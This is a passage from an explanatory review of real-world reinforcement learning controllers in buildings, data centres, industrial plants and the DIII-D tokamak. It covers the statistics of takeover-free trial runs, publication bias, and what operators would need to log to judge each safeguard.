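A controller's benefits in the field may also differ from those in simulation. In *Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller*, Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to control a cooling valve directly in a 23 m² office near Zurich. In simulation, it used 15–50% less energy than three rule-based controllers. Over two months in the real office, it kept the temperature within its range 68% better than the best of those controllers without using extra energy, but the paper did not report an energy saving.

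### Data centres

Among these newer trials, the longest run without violating any safety or operating constraint was in a large working data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan et al. (2025) trained an agent on past records and then let it control the air-cooling units in closed loop. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the agent reduced cooling energy by 14–21%.

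Meta has used reinforcement learning since 2021 to choose how much air to supply to its data centres. Its 2024 paper, *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, reports that one pilot region used 20% less energy for its supply fans and 4% less water. The energy figure covers only the fans, so it is not comparable with a 20% saving on all cooling.

### Power, water and chemicals

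Reports of AI in other industries often use the same words for very different arrangements. "Deployed" can describe a program that only displays advice or an agent that changes setpoints every five minutes.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe *DeepThermal*, a reinforcement learning system that learns a simulation of a coal-fired power station's combustion from operating records, then trains an agent to burn the fuel more efficiently. They report that four large power stations in China have deployed it and that it improved efficiency in real-world experiments. But deployment doesn't necessarily mean that the agent changes settings without an operator's approval, so DeepThermal is weak evidence about closed-loop safeguards.

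*GVFs in the Real World* (2023) uses reinforcement learning methods to make predictions at a working drinking-water plant, but not to control it. Even prediction is hard there, because the sensor data are noisy and incomplete and the plant switches between producing water and cleaning its filters. RLCore's commercial product, RLTune, goes further by adding a continually learning layer that works alongside a plant's existing controls, according to the company's announcement in Water Online, *RLCore Unveils RLTune* (2026). RLCore says the product helps utilities use 15–25% less energy and chemicals, but the announcement doesn't describe a trial that produced this figure.

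In November 2026, the chemical company Evonik published *When the Plant Thinks Ahead*, which describes COMPAS, a system at its Oxeno business's sites in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Engineers simulated more than a million operating conditions and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models recommend efficient operating points on a dashboard, and operators make the final decision. COMPAS is therefore in advisory mode, and Evonik does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

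In its first applications, COMPAS reduced steam use per unit of product by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. Evonik says such plants often keep a safety margin to maintain product quality, and the models help operators find more efficient operating points that still meet the specification. This margin is the back-off described in the previous section, so a plant can recover some of the efficiency it loses to back-off without giving a learned agent control.

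### Seconds of control in a fusion experiment

DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, an extremely hot gas. Each experiment, or shot, lasts only seconds. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025) describes software that runs learned controllers there, including one trained with reinforcement learning. The software handles the steps from processing sensor data to producing the final actuator commands.

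In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (2026), researchers used an agent to adjust the heating so that the plasma would match a target rotation in one shot and a target temperature in another. They evaluated 2.5 seconds of each shot and call the shots demonstrations, not statistically significant evidence of improvement.

Other experiments used agents to control the plasma's shape and position. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports errors below 2 cm at low plasma pressure and larger errors as the pressure rose. The agent had trained mostly on plasma without the extra heating that raises the pressure. In simulations for *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026), a conventional controller settled closer to the target shape than the agent did at the operating point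 engineers had tuned it for. The agent's main advantage was that it could keep working when sensors failed.

These experiments show that learned controllers can run on demanding equipment, but they do not clearly show an agent choosing setpoints for loops that could continue without it. They also provide little evidence about reversion after weeks of operation, since every shot ends within seconds.

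### What a clean run proves

During the 840-hour trial at ENEOS Materials, the operators never had to take over from the agent. This does not mean that the agent would never need a takeover. If takeovers happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $T$ hours is

$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda T}.$$

The highest rate still compatible with a clean run at 95% confidence is the one that gives a 5% chance of such a run. Setting $e^{-\lambda T}=0.05$ gives $\lambda=\ln 20/T$, or about $3/T$:

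| Length of clean run | Highest compatible rate | Events per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 840 hours | One per 280 hours | 31 |
| 2,000 hours | One per 670 hours | 13 |
| 1 year | One per 4 months | 3 |
| 10 years | One per 3.3 years | 0.3 |

The 35 days without a takeover don't rule out that the ENEOS agent needed one every 12 days on average. At that rate, the operators would still have had a 5% chance of seeing none. The true rate may be far lower. A count of takeovers over the agent's four years of operation since then would be much more informative, because it would cover about 40 times as many days.

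Operators may also miss some bad setpoints, so the number of takeovers can understate how often they occur. If operators notice only half of them, the 840 hours are compatible with one bad setpoint every 140 hours. The calculation also assumes that later operation will resemble the trial. The ENEOS trial ran in January and February, so it could not test the agent in summer heat. An agent that retrains every day may come to behave differently from the one that was tested.

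Selective publication makes runs without a takeover look more impressive than they are. Suppose 20 plants each test an agent for 840 hours, and the true rate is one takeover per 840 hours. About seven plants will have no takeovers by luck. If only those seven publish, readers will see 5,880 hours without a takeover and conclude that the rate is at most one per 1,960 hours, which is less than half the true rate.

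Publication bias may skew the reported results for learned supervisors, though nobody knows by how much. Companies that sell or use these systems wrote many of the reports, and they have little reason to publish a failed trial. The detailed accounts of the overheated office and the five interruptions in the house come from research teams. These teams disclosed more, so their agents may not have been worse than the others.

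### What operators would need to log

Published savings usually describe the whole arrangement. To find out what each safeguard contributes, a plant has to record what the agent requested as well as what the equipment did:

| Safeguard | What to record | What this can show |
|---|---|---|
| Range and rate limits | Each request before and after every limit | How often each limit changes a setpoint, and by how much |
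| Filter or simulation check | Rejected setpoints, predicted violations, replacements and the load that followed | How many rejections were false alarms |
| Reversion | Trigger, state of the plant, highest temperature afterwards and time until the agent returned | Whether the incumbent took over early enough, and how many hours of savings the plant lost |
| Operator veto | When the setpoint appeared, when the operator refused it, and why | Reaction times and missing constraints |
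| Interlocks | Every activation and the setpoints before it | Whether the agent makes dangerous situations more frequent |

The plant also needs to log its hours in advisory mode, in closed-loop mode and under the incumbent, because three reversions in a week is a very different result from three in a year. It should also record the setpoint the incumbent would have chosen at each decision, and the agent's version, which shows whether an update caused a change.

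Engineers can't tell from a log of interventions, even a complete one, how many accidents the filter prevented. If a filter rejects 200 setpoints in a year, they can simulate each one with the weather and load that actually followed. If 150 stay within the limits in simulation, the filter prevented at most 50 violations, because the agent might have corrected some of the other setpoints in time. This estimate depends on the simulation's accuracy, so engineers also need to compare simulated results for accepted setpoints with what the plant actually did.

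Operators' vigilance needs a different test, because a log cannot show which bad setpoints they would have missed. Engineers could occasionally display a bad setpoint that the control system cannot carry out, to see whether the operator refuses it. If operators catch 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. Twenty tests are therefore enough to reveal that operators catch very few bad setpoints, but too few to measure a good detection rate precisely.

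A full record of an agent's decisions is small enough to store easily. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. At 100 eight-byte numbers per decision, a year's record takes about 84 megabytes.
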